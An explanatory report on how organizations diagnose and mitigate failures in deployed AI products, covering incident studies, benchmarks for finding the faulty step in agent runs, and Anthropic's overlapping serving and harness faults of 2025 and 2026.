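# How organizations respond when a deployed AI model fails and the cause is unknown

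## What it takes to diagnose a failing AI model

A deployed AI model is one in everyday use, such as answering customers, writing code or screening bank transactions. The developer is the organization that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it into a working product. One company may do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or they can be separate companies, as when a bank builds its help desk on a model it rents. Eventually such a product starts giving worse answers than it used to, or answers nobody wanted, and someone has to decide how to respond.

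Diagnosis means finding the root cause of a failure, which is the change or condition whose removal would have prevented it, and testing that it really is the cause. In AI products, diagnosis can be slow and sometimes fails, so operators may have to act without it. Its difficulty depends a good deal on where in the product the fault is.

### The layers of a deployed AI product

What users think of as "the model" is a stack of things that different teams, and sometimes different companies, look after. For a large language model, a system that writes text one small piece at a time, the main layers are these:

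- The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a developer sets by training and that turn an input into an output.
- Post-training is the later round of training that shapes how the model behaves with users, such as its tone and what it refuses. It alters the same weights, but with other data and other goals, so it can go wrong separately.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message.
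- The harness is the software around the model. It supplies context, tools and settings, and it determines, for example, how much of a long conversation the model still receives.
- The serving layer is the chips and programs that run the weights and deliver the text.

A fault in any of these can produce the same bad answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has twice received near-identical complaints caused by faults in different parts of the system. In August and September 2025, users reported erratic, degraded responses, and the company eventually found three separate bugs in its serving layer, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the serving layer was fine and attributes the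 problem to a default setting, a harness bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt.

A clearer example is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download and host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the model on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The benchmark used about 4,000 requests to test tool calls, which are structured messages a model sends to have other software do something, such as run a search. Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 valid calls on vLLM. Anyone who had used only the vLLM version would have concluded that the model was bad at using tools.

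The engineer then assembled the prompts by hand and sent them in, skipping vLLM's formatting step. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that the formatting was at fault. vLLM had been silently dropping a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text. Two smaller faults then emerged, and fixing all three raised the count to about 1,000. Some of the remaining errors came from the model, which occasionally called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has an extra component that blocks such calls, so its customers never saw these errors.

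Moonshot AI now publishes a test suite for companies that host its models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell a defect in the model from a deviation in how a host runs it. Running the full suite to separate the two takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

Engineers can also lose days by blaming the wrong part of the system. TechTarget's *Why enterprise AI needs diagnostic intelligence*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical delivery company whose arrival-time predictions suddenly become erratic. Its engineers retrain the model, then discover days later that a map supplier had changed how it encodes its data.

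### How an ordinary software bug differs

Engineers have an established routine for diagnosing faulty software. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on keeping large services running, starts from a report that gives the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. Engineers then form hypotheses and test them. They look at what changed recently, or they split the system in half, check which half works properly, and repeat with the other half until they find the faulty component. Suppose a checkout page charges tax twice. An engineer reproduces the error, traces it to one line of code, corrects the line and makes the same purchase again. If the tax is now right, the work is mostly done.

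A language model's failure can be hard to reproduce. Most services pick each next word partly at random, but switching the randomness off does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes too. So a bad answer on a busy afternoon may not come back when an engineer tries the same prompt at night.

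Engineers can remove this variation by making the model add numbers in the same order at every batch size, but this slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab's version slowed serving by 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a later implementation with an average slowdown of about 34%. That seems tolerable for a debugging session but expensive for a service with millions of users.

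The team also has to work out what to repair. Engineers can trace a fault in the harness or the serving layer to a line of code, as the vLLM engineer did by fairly traditional means, but they can't do this for a fault in the weights. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (Murphy and Underwood, 2025), an essay on running machine-learning systems in production, points out that the usual emergency measure of building and shipping a corrected program has no good equivalent for a model. Rebuilding the program that loads the model rarely helps, because that program is only a thin layer. Building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months. Even a change to the system prompt or some light retraining may take days or weeks if the team tests it systematically.

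Retesting is also hard because a good answer can take many forms. Murphy and Underwood imagine a stored test that asks how many legs humans have and expects "two". A newer model replies that most people have two, though some have one or none because of accident or illness. That answer is arguably better, but an automatic check will flag it as a deviation. If a deployer rents its model, the provider can also change the weights, system prompt or safety filters without changing the product name, and few customers would be able to detect it.

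*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns from all its inputs at once, so altering one can shift the importance of all the others. Suppose a model forecasts heating demand from a thermometer that reads five degrees too high. In training, the model has in effect learned to subtract five. If someone then repairs the thermometer, the model still subtracts five and its forecasts get worse. The paper describes the same thing happening when one team corrects a signal without telling another team whose model depends on it. It also notes that when several models contribute to one prediction, making one of them more accurate can make the combined prediction less accurate, if that model's remaining errors now coincide with those of the others.

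They were writing about prediction systems, years before chatbots, but the principle applies to both. One of the 2026 faults at Anthropic was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing but was later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set.

Conventional software isn't easy to diagnose either. According to Google's chapter, engineers working on live systems can often establish only probable causes, because several factors combine or because triggering the failure again would be unacceptable. AI products have these difficulties in addition to their own.

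OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex, its coding agent, shows how much work a diagnosis can take. Users had been complaining since a new model launched in September, although the company's own metrics showed no clear decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a squad whose only job was to think of possible causes and rule out or fix each one. The company moved its staff onto the same setup as its customers, removed more than 60 feature switches to simplify the system, tested each type of hardware separately, and compared the exact input reaching the model across months of software versions.

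The squad found some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that quality fell each time the harness condensed a long conversation into a summary. Two stray line breaks in the input were harmless. The squad found no single large cause, and Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of small faults and changing use. The squad also missed a separate harness fault, which the developer John Zachary Fitch later traced to a change that had shipped on October 1, before the investigation began. He reported the fault and its cause in January 2026. It altered the settings that Codex passed to the programs it launched, but only in some environments and without producing an error message.

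### Four stages of incident work

Large cloud companies handle a failure in four stages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages at Microsoft. Detection is noticing a problem, through an automatic monitor or a complaint. Triage is assigning the incident to a team, sometimes after several reassignments. In diagnosis, that team searches logs and configuration settings for the root cause. Mitigation is any action that reduces the harm.

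Mitigation often runs alongside diagnosis and can come well before it, despite the order of the list. Google's chapter tells engineers facing a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause and first get the service working as well as possible. They can divert traffic, switch off a subsystem or freeze everything. The chapter also tells them to save the logs as they do this. This matters because a quick mitigation can erase the state that an investigator would want to examine.

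Knowing the cause of a failure does not determine how engineers fix it. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs caused 21.5%, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Even if all of those changes fixed code bugs, roughly two thirds of the code-bug incidents were resolved another way. The researchers selected only incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis, so not knowing the cause can't be the whole explanation. They point to tight deadlines, which lead engineers to prefer quick measures such as rolling back to an earlier version.

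### Somani's account of debuggability

Neel Somani, a computer science researcher, thinks operators lose a great deal when they stop a failure without understanding it. Somani's argument starts from the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which The Signal's *Neel Somani* (2026) was recommending to executives by January 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Somani wants the field to aim for what the essay calls debuggability, which has three parts.

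Localization means identifying the internal mechanism responsible for a behaviour. A good localization should be testable by searching a bounded set of inputs, D, for counterexamples, meaning inputs where the behaviour appears although the mechanism is inactive, or where the mechanism is active but the behaviour does not appear. Intervention means changing that mechanism so that the bad behaviour disappears on D and nothing else on D gets worse. Certification means proving a claim for every input in D, for example that the model never produces a harmful word there. Testing a sample cannot prove such a claim, so Somani relies on formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to prove properties of safety-critical software.

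Somani does not expect anyone to prove that a model will never cause harm, or to find one privileged cause for each output. The essay's comparison is with the Chrome web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch fixes one vulnerability without introducing another.

Space Coast Daily's *Neel Somani* (2026), a promotional profile, claims that without these capabilities, an organization whose system fails is left with "guesswork, costly rollbacks, or acceptance of known flaws". The profile cites no incident and gives no figure for what any of these cost, so the claim is still an argument rather than a finding.

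The argument in Somani's essay has some force. Requiring a repair to have no side effects addresses the difficulty that Sculley and colleagues described, and an organization that could meet that requirement would be much better placed to respond to a failure. But the essay's precedents are small circuits and network components on restricted inputs, which are far from a product in service. Nobody knows how to specify "writes good code" as a bounded set of inputs, either.

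Specialists disagree about whether interpretability research is moving toward the ability to diagnose failing models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have produced no real insight into how AI systems behave. Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how a leading team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and turned to narrower work that it can test on current ones.

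A more basic objection is that Somani's programme looks inside the weights, while the faults that investigators pinned down at Anthropic and on vLLM were mostly outside the weights. A perfect map of Kimi K2's internal circuits would not have revealed that vLLM was dropping a setting. Diagnosing that fault required comparing two services and building a prompt by hand. Finding the cause may not always be worth the effort, since some remedies work without it.

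The profile's list of alternatives also leaves out switching the product off, and it groups adding a sentence to the system prompt with retraining the model as "guesswork", though the two differ greatly in price and in how easily an operator can undo them. An operator without a diagnosis can roll back to an earlier version, suspend the product or cancel a release, steer the existing model with new instructions and filters, update the model based on a best guess, or accept the flaw and keep the model running.

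## How failures are noticed and how often their causes are found

How much better diagnosis would help depends partly on how often operators have to act without knowing the cause of a failure. No incident study measures this directly. Some researchers have recorded who noticed each failure, how long it lasted and what ended it, and others have tested how well a program can find the mistake in a failed run.

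### Incidents at Microsoft

In the largest study, Chen and colleagues used records from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's internal incident database. They examined hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents, and an equal number from other cloud services, to learn how incidents were noticed and how long they lasted. Two researchers also read a smaller sample of severe incidents and sorted them by hand according to cause and remedy.

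Customers or engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other services. Automatic monitors caught the rest, but 11.0% of their alerts for AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. These differences are partly due to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and teams had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. A monitor that counts failed requests doesn't detect answers that are fluent but wrong.

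The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 units against 0.65. The paper omits the real durations because of company policy, so the units could be hours or days, but the ratio of about 1.7 is still informative. The gap held for every type of remedy. Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to diagnosis, because one symptom can have several causes. Gibberish output, for instance, can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting or a code bug.

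Engineers ended 22.4% of the severe incidents with what the paper calls ad-hoc fixes, which are steps improvised for one situation. Another 19.7% went away by themselves. Rollback ended 15.2% and code fixes 7.6%. Changes to settings or infrastructure and fixes by customers or partners ended the rest.

A high share of ad-hoc fixes is poor evidence that a company is struggling to diagnose its failures, even though such fixes resemble the "guesswork" in the promotional profile of Somani. Chen and colleagues write that engineers may not know the cause when they improvise. But in one of their examples, a malicious user had got around a limit on batch size, and the engineers blocked the user and enforced the limit, so they evidently knew what was wrong. Ad-hoc fixes were also much more common in Microsoft's other services, at 54.7%, and those services recovered faster.

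The study has serious limits as evidence on this question. It covers one company, and its data end in early 2024. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents involved invalid output, a category that includes malfunctioning content filters. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. Since every severe incident in the sample had a root cause on file, it can't show how often engineers fail to find one.

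A newer Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), also emphasizes availability. It examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves language, vision and speech models. Automatic checks detected 74% of them before a customer complained. Monitors caught 61.7% in the earlier study, but the two studies cover different services and the newer one leaves out minor incidents, so the difference does not establish a trend.

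In the newer sample, engineers only watched 75 of the 156 incidents and did nothing else, generally because the fault was transient or the service recovered on its own. They ended 28% with a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, and most of the rest by adding capacity, restarting machines or rerouting traffic. Hotfixes took longest because engineers had to validate them. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 49 hours to mitigate in May 2025, up from 32 hours in April.

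Ranganathan and colleagues assigned every incident a cause, but their most common categories, "timeouts" and "resource exhaustion", describe how a system failed more than what made it fail. Their results therefore don't show that diagnosis nearly always succeeds. Only about five of the 156 incidents involved invalid outputs.

### Failures that set off no alarm

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents from products that chain several AI components together. In 51% of them, the product kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

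In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Queries still went through the old model, so their numbers no longer matched those in the index. The search kept returning documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. The 4.2-day average is rough because the paper is short and its 53 company incidents come from only a few organizations.

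*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a single system, a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and messages. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green for between 13 hours and 60 days. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests, a person discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and finding it odd.

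A logging mistake put error messages into a model's source material, and the model wrote them up as industry news. The resulting digest analysed a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An ordinary program would probably have passed on the error messages unchanged, and a reader would have recognized them.

The 60-day failure had little to do with AI, but it shows how a diagnosis can go wrong. Backups to an external disk kept failing, and over several weeks the investigation used data to rule out six explanations in turn. The operating system was denying scheduled jobs access to the disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigation recorded as normal.

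Wu also checked whether the system's audits could have caught 15 of the incidents beforehand, and found that they would have fully caught none. With the guards Wu added afterwards, the audits would at least partly block a repeat of 13. This is one operator's judgement of their own system, with an AI assistant helping to classify the incidents and no independent reviewers. Still, it is plausible that tests are much better at catching a known fault again than a new one.

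### What outsiders learn about causes

Customers of AI companies have less information about failures than any of these investigators. *AIDA* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 service incidents at 30 AI and cloud providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the vendors' status reports, 95% gave no root cause. When the cause of a disruption at a model company was available, it was most often a cloud supplier (27%), followed by a deployment or configuration change (20%) and overload (19%).

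The registry covers outages rather than bad answers, and a company may well know a cause that it doesn't publish. Even then, a deployer who sees only "resolved" on a status page has no basis for judging whether the fault will return.

The rate of successful diagnosis remains unknown. Chen and colleagues required a known root cause for each incident in their severe sample, Paul and Nandy required one for every incident, and Wei Wu counted only failures with a completed postmortem. These collections are useful for studying identified causes, but they leave out the failures most relevant here, those that were never explained.

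### Programs that look for the decisive mistake

Researchers can measure diagnosis more directly by giving a program a failure whose cause is already known. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could infer causes from written reports of cloud incidents, and the models often made up plausible-sounding explanations. One model correctly identified file upload as the affected feature but attributed the failure to a generic problem in the "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads requests across servers. The reports contained little context, which made guessing more likely. Automatic scoring can also give credit for such an answer because it repeats many of the right words.

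Most recent work concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in steps, calling tools and often passing work to one another. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify the step that caused the failure. The log is usually complete, but the mistake can occur long before its effects are visible. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, which nobody notices until the agent is stuck in an endless loop.

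The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated agent systems and 58 from hand-built ones. For each run, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a program identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

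*LongRCA Bench* (Yunfei Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip-planning run that shows the difference between identifying the agent that failed and identifying the step where it failed. At step 73 the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as if they covered a two-night stay, and it repeated this through step 77. A later check corrected the food budget but not the lodging total. A program that blames the accommodation agent at step 74 has identified the right agent but missed the step where the error began, even though step 74 contains the lodging that ended up in the itinerary. Agent accuracy is usually higher than step accuracy because a run has few agents and many steps.

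LongRCA Bench consists of 1,140 failed runs from tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites. The runs average 156 steps, and a median of 48 steps follow the decisive mistake. Yunfei Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods for finding that mistake, all using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best method identified the correct step with 13.2% accuracy.

Binary search was one of the weaker methods, at 3.4%. It resembles the halving routine in Google's troubleshooting chapter, but an engineer can run each half of a system, while the model only reads the log and predicts which half contains the mistake. One early wrong prediction therefore sends the search into the wrong part of the log.

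The team's own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It splits the log into segments, summarizes them, and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instruction one agent gave another. Finally, the model classifies the mistake as either already present in the instruction or introduced when the second agent carried it out. This check is sensible because an agent that faithfully follows a bad instruction is easy to blame for the mistake.

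RCTA named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would score only about 11 points lower, at 40.3%. Human annotators also found the task hard. When two of them labelled the same run independently, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements, but some of the programs' answers that were marked wrong are probably defensible readings of an ambiguous log.

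Another approach is to give the program a checklist. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) built AgentScope, which turns an agent's log into a graph of linked steps and checks it for ten kinds of failure, such as stopping too early or making a tool choice that contradicts the agent's reasoning. It collects every suspicious step, then selects the one that best explains the outcome. On AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs that the same team made by inserting faults into successful ones, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found the exact faulty step in 31.4% of runs. Asking the model directly found it in at most 3.6%.

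That gap overstates AgentScope's general advantage because the team used the same ten categories to insert the faults and to design the checks. On Who&When with GPT-5.1, AgentScope tied with the better of the two simple methods on the automatically generated runs and did slightly worse on the hand-built ones.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained linear probes to recognize the faulty step from the internal activity of the model doing the diagnosing. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. With Qwen 7B, a small open-weight model, the best prompting method found the exact step in 14.3% of the automatically generated runs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. The researchers conclude that the model contains information about the mistake that doesn't appear in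 its answers. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2%.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which had trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark. But the result is relevant to Somani's argument because looking inside a model helped with diagnosis. The probes helped by improving the investigator, though, and did not show what internal mechanism led the original agent to make its mistake.

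### Why the scores are hard to compare

| Benchmark | Model reading the log | Method | Exact step | Agent or role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated runs | GPT-5.1 | Step-by-step reading | 25.4% | not given | Bi and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically generated runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Direct prompting | 52.4% | 65.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, hand-built runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Direct prompting | 35.7% | 67.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
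| Who&When, all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Five existing methods | 30.4–36.4% | not listed | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best existing method | 13.2% | 27.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RCTA | 24.1% | 51.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AgentErrata | GPT-5.1 | AgentScope | 31.4% | not measured | Bi and colleagues |

Ranking these methods by the exact-step column would be a mistake. With the same model, the five existing methods scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA Bench. Longer logs may explain some of the drop, but the tasks and the way the agents worked together also differ between the benchmarks.

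The benchmarks differ on what counts as the right answer. Who&When generally marks the first mistake. AgentScope selects the mistake with the greatest effect on the outcome, and with GPT-5.1 it often picked a later step in the same chain of errors. Who&When scores that as wrong, although an engineer might find it just as useful. The way agent accuracy is measured also differs. Zheng and colleagues take the agent from whichever step the program named, while LongRCA Bench requires the role as a separate answer.

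Reported accuracy is much higher when near misses count as correct. Bi and colleagues report accuracy of up to 77.8% on the automatically generated Who&When runs, but they count any answer within three steps of the labeled step as correct. Those runs average about nine steps. In a nine-step run, always answering "step five" would be correct unless the mistake was in the first or last step.

The choice of model also matters. In the same tests, the five commercial models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the automatically generated runs, against 8% to 22% for Zheng and colleagues' small open-weight models. Zheng and colleagues play down the choice of model, and size did make little consistent difference among their small models. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages for hand-built runs come from only 28 cases, and Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.6 Terra, 39.3%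 to 35.7%, is a single run.

Even a perfect score would leave part of the diagnosis undone. In the trip-planning example, an operator who knows that the mistake began at step 73 still doesn't know whether to change the model, rewrite its instructions or have the booking tool label its prices "per night". To establish a root cause, the operator would have to make one of those changes and run the task again.

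### Diagnosis without full access

The benchmarks also assume that the investigator has the whole record. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the coding agent Claude Code through eight real database incidents at a large technology company. The faults were in ordinary software, so the incidents are weak evidence about misbehaving models, but the agent had to work under the restrictions of production systems.

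Five of the incidents arose only when many operations ran at once, and in all five the agent's first diagnosis was wrong. The agent could read the code, but a human had to run its queries on the live database. By the time a result came back, the lock blocking the system could have disappeared. In one incident, the team took measurements that ruled out six explanations before it solved the problem by raising a limit in the settings from five to eight.

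Pinto attributes the false starts mainly to missing access. In one incident this was the only obstacle, and in the other four the agent also reasoned badly, for example by sticking to an early idea. When the agent based a fix on a wrong guess, the team had to deploy the fix and wait to see whether it worked. Pinto directed the agent and had no comparison in which it had full access, so the study can't show how many false starts better access would have prevented. But the explanation fits the evidence, and a deployer that rents its model usually can't see the provider's internal logs or recent changes, so it faces a similar obstacle.

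## Two long searches for a cause at Anthropic

Anthropic trains Claude, runs much of the serving layer and writes the harness for Claude Code, its coding agent. Its engineers therefore had far more access than engineers at a company that rents a model, but they still needed weeks to explain the complaints of 2025 and 2026. In each search, they found three separate faults that had overlapped, and they traced none of them to the model's weights.

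### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault began on August 5, when the routing software started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed its load increased the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

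The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

The second fault began on August 25. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and some code had syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers rolled the change back.

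The third fault, also from late August, was in the step that picks the next word. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the serving software keeps the most likely candidates and draws one. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find those candidates, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. New code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, which sometimes made the method drop the most likely word.

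Engineers had seen this symptom before. In December 2024 they noticed that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable word when randomness was turned off, and they added a workaround. One cause was that some operations used a 16-bit number format and others a more precise 32-bit one, so they rounded differently. For example, probabilities of 0.4006 and 0.4009 both become about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit operation treats the two words as tied while a 32-bit operation ranks the second higher. In August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. Their diagnosis was partly right, but the approximate method also had a deeper bug that produced completely wrong results at certain batch sizes, and the workaround had been hiding it for eight months.

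This bug was very hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. They rolled back the affected code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there. Later they switched to an exact method of finding the candidates and accepted a small loss of speed.

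Anthropic's understanding of the incident was still changing while it made these repairs. On September 9, it announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that picks one wrong word may correct itself in the next sentence and still pass the test, although a user would find the answer odd. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures users reported.

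Because the faults overlapped, users' complaints contradicted each other. At the end of August, a Sonnet 4 user could run into the routing fault, the stray characters and possibly the dropped words. A Haiku 3.5 user could run into only the dropped words, and a customer on Google's cloud would probably have noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic had no system for matching online reports to recent infrastructure changes, and nobody immediately connected the two.

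Afterwards the company developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the systems that customers use. Testing there seems the right remedy for the routing fault in particular, since a test sent straight to a healthy server can't detect that a router is sending customers to a different one. The changes offered less protection against the next set of faults, which were in the product built around the model.

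### The calendar of the 2026 faults

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and published its findings on April 23. The first of the three causes was a deliberate change to Claude Code's effort setting, which determines how long the model reasons before it acts. In February the default was high, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so on March 4 the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box.

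Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see, with notices at startup and a selector, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

The second cause was a bug in a change meant to save money and time. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause, the cache expires and the system must process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, engineers shipped a change on March 26 that was intended to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after a pause of more than an hour.

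Instead, the harness deleted Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current reasoning disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also made the cached copy useless, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10.

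The third cause was a pair of length limits in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on April 16 Anthropic launched it with an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

| Dates in 2026 | Faults present | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Medium effort by default | Shallower work, unless the user had raised the setting |
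| March 26–April 6 | Medium effort and the reasoning bug | Shallower work, plus forgetfulness and fast-draining limits after a long pause |
| April 7–9 | The reasoning bug | Forgetfulness and fast-draining limits, but only after a long pause |
| April 10–15 | None of the three | No effect from these faults |
| April 16–20 | Length limits in the system prompt | Worse coding, now on Opus 4.7 as well as the older models |

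Suppose two developers compared their experiences on April 2. One had set the effort to high and worked all morning without a break, so neither fault affected the session. The other had used the default effort and resumed a session after a two-hour meeting, so both faults affected it. They could have been using the same model on the same kind of task, and the first might reasonably have suspected the second of writing bad prompts.

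By April 8 the default was back to high, but the second developer's sessions would still have gone wrong after every long meeting. Anyone judging by that developer's complaints would have concluded that the reversal had failed, although it had removed a real cause. Overlapping faults like these are hard to diagnose because removing any one of them would not have stopped the complaints.

News coverage also lagged behind the faults. On April 14, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers had seen a significant decline in Claude and linked the complaints to the lower effort setting. Anthropic had reversed that change a week earlier, and none of the three faults was present when the article appeared.

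### Finding the reasoning bug and the prompt line

The change that caused the reasoning bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and everyday use by staff. These checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and few tests include a wait that long.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One concerned how the servers queued messages and ran only inside Anthropic, so employees used a slightly different system from customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the customers' version could miss it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.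 OpenAI had taken much the same step during its Codex investigation.

The company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to test. The company also didn't report how often the reviewer flags harmless changes, which matters because a reviewer that flags everything would also have found this bug.

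The engineers found the prompt line by ablation. They ran a set of evaluations with the full system prompt, then reran them with one line removed at a time and compared the scores. Because the other lines stay in place, this method can catch an instruction that does harm only in combination with others. Anthropic says the length limits hurt coding quality in this way.

The 3% drop appeared on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On its own this is modest evidence. Anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will see a few drops by chance, and Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. A drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting a sentence has little downside, so the company had good reason to act without stronger proof.

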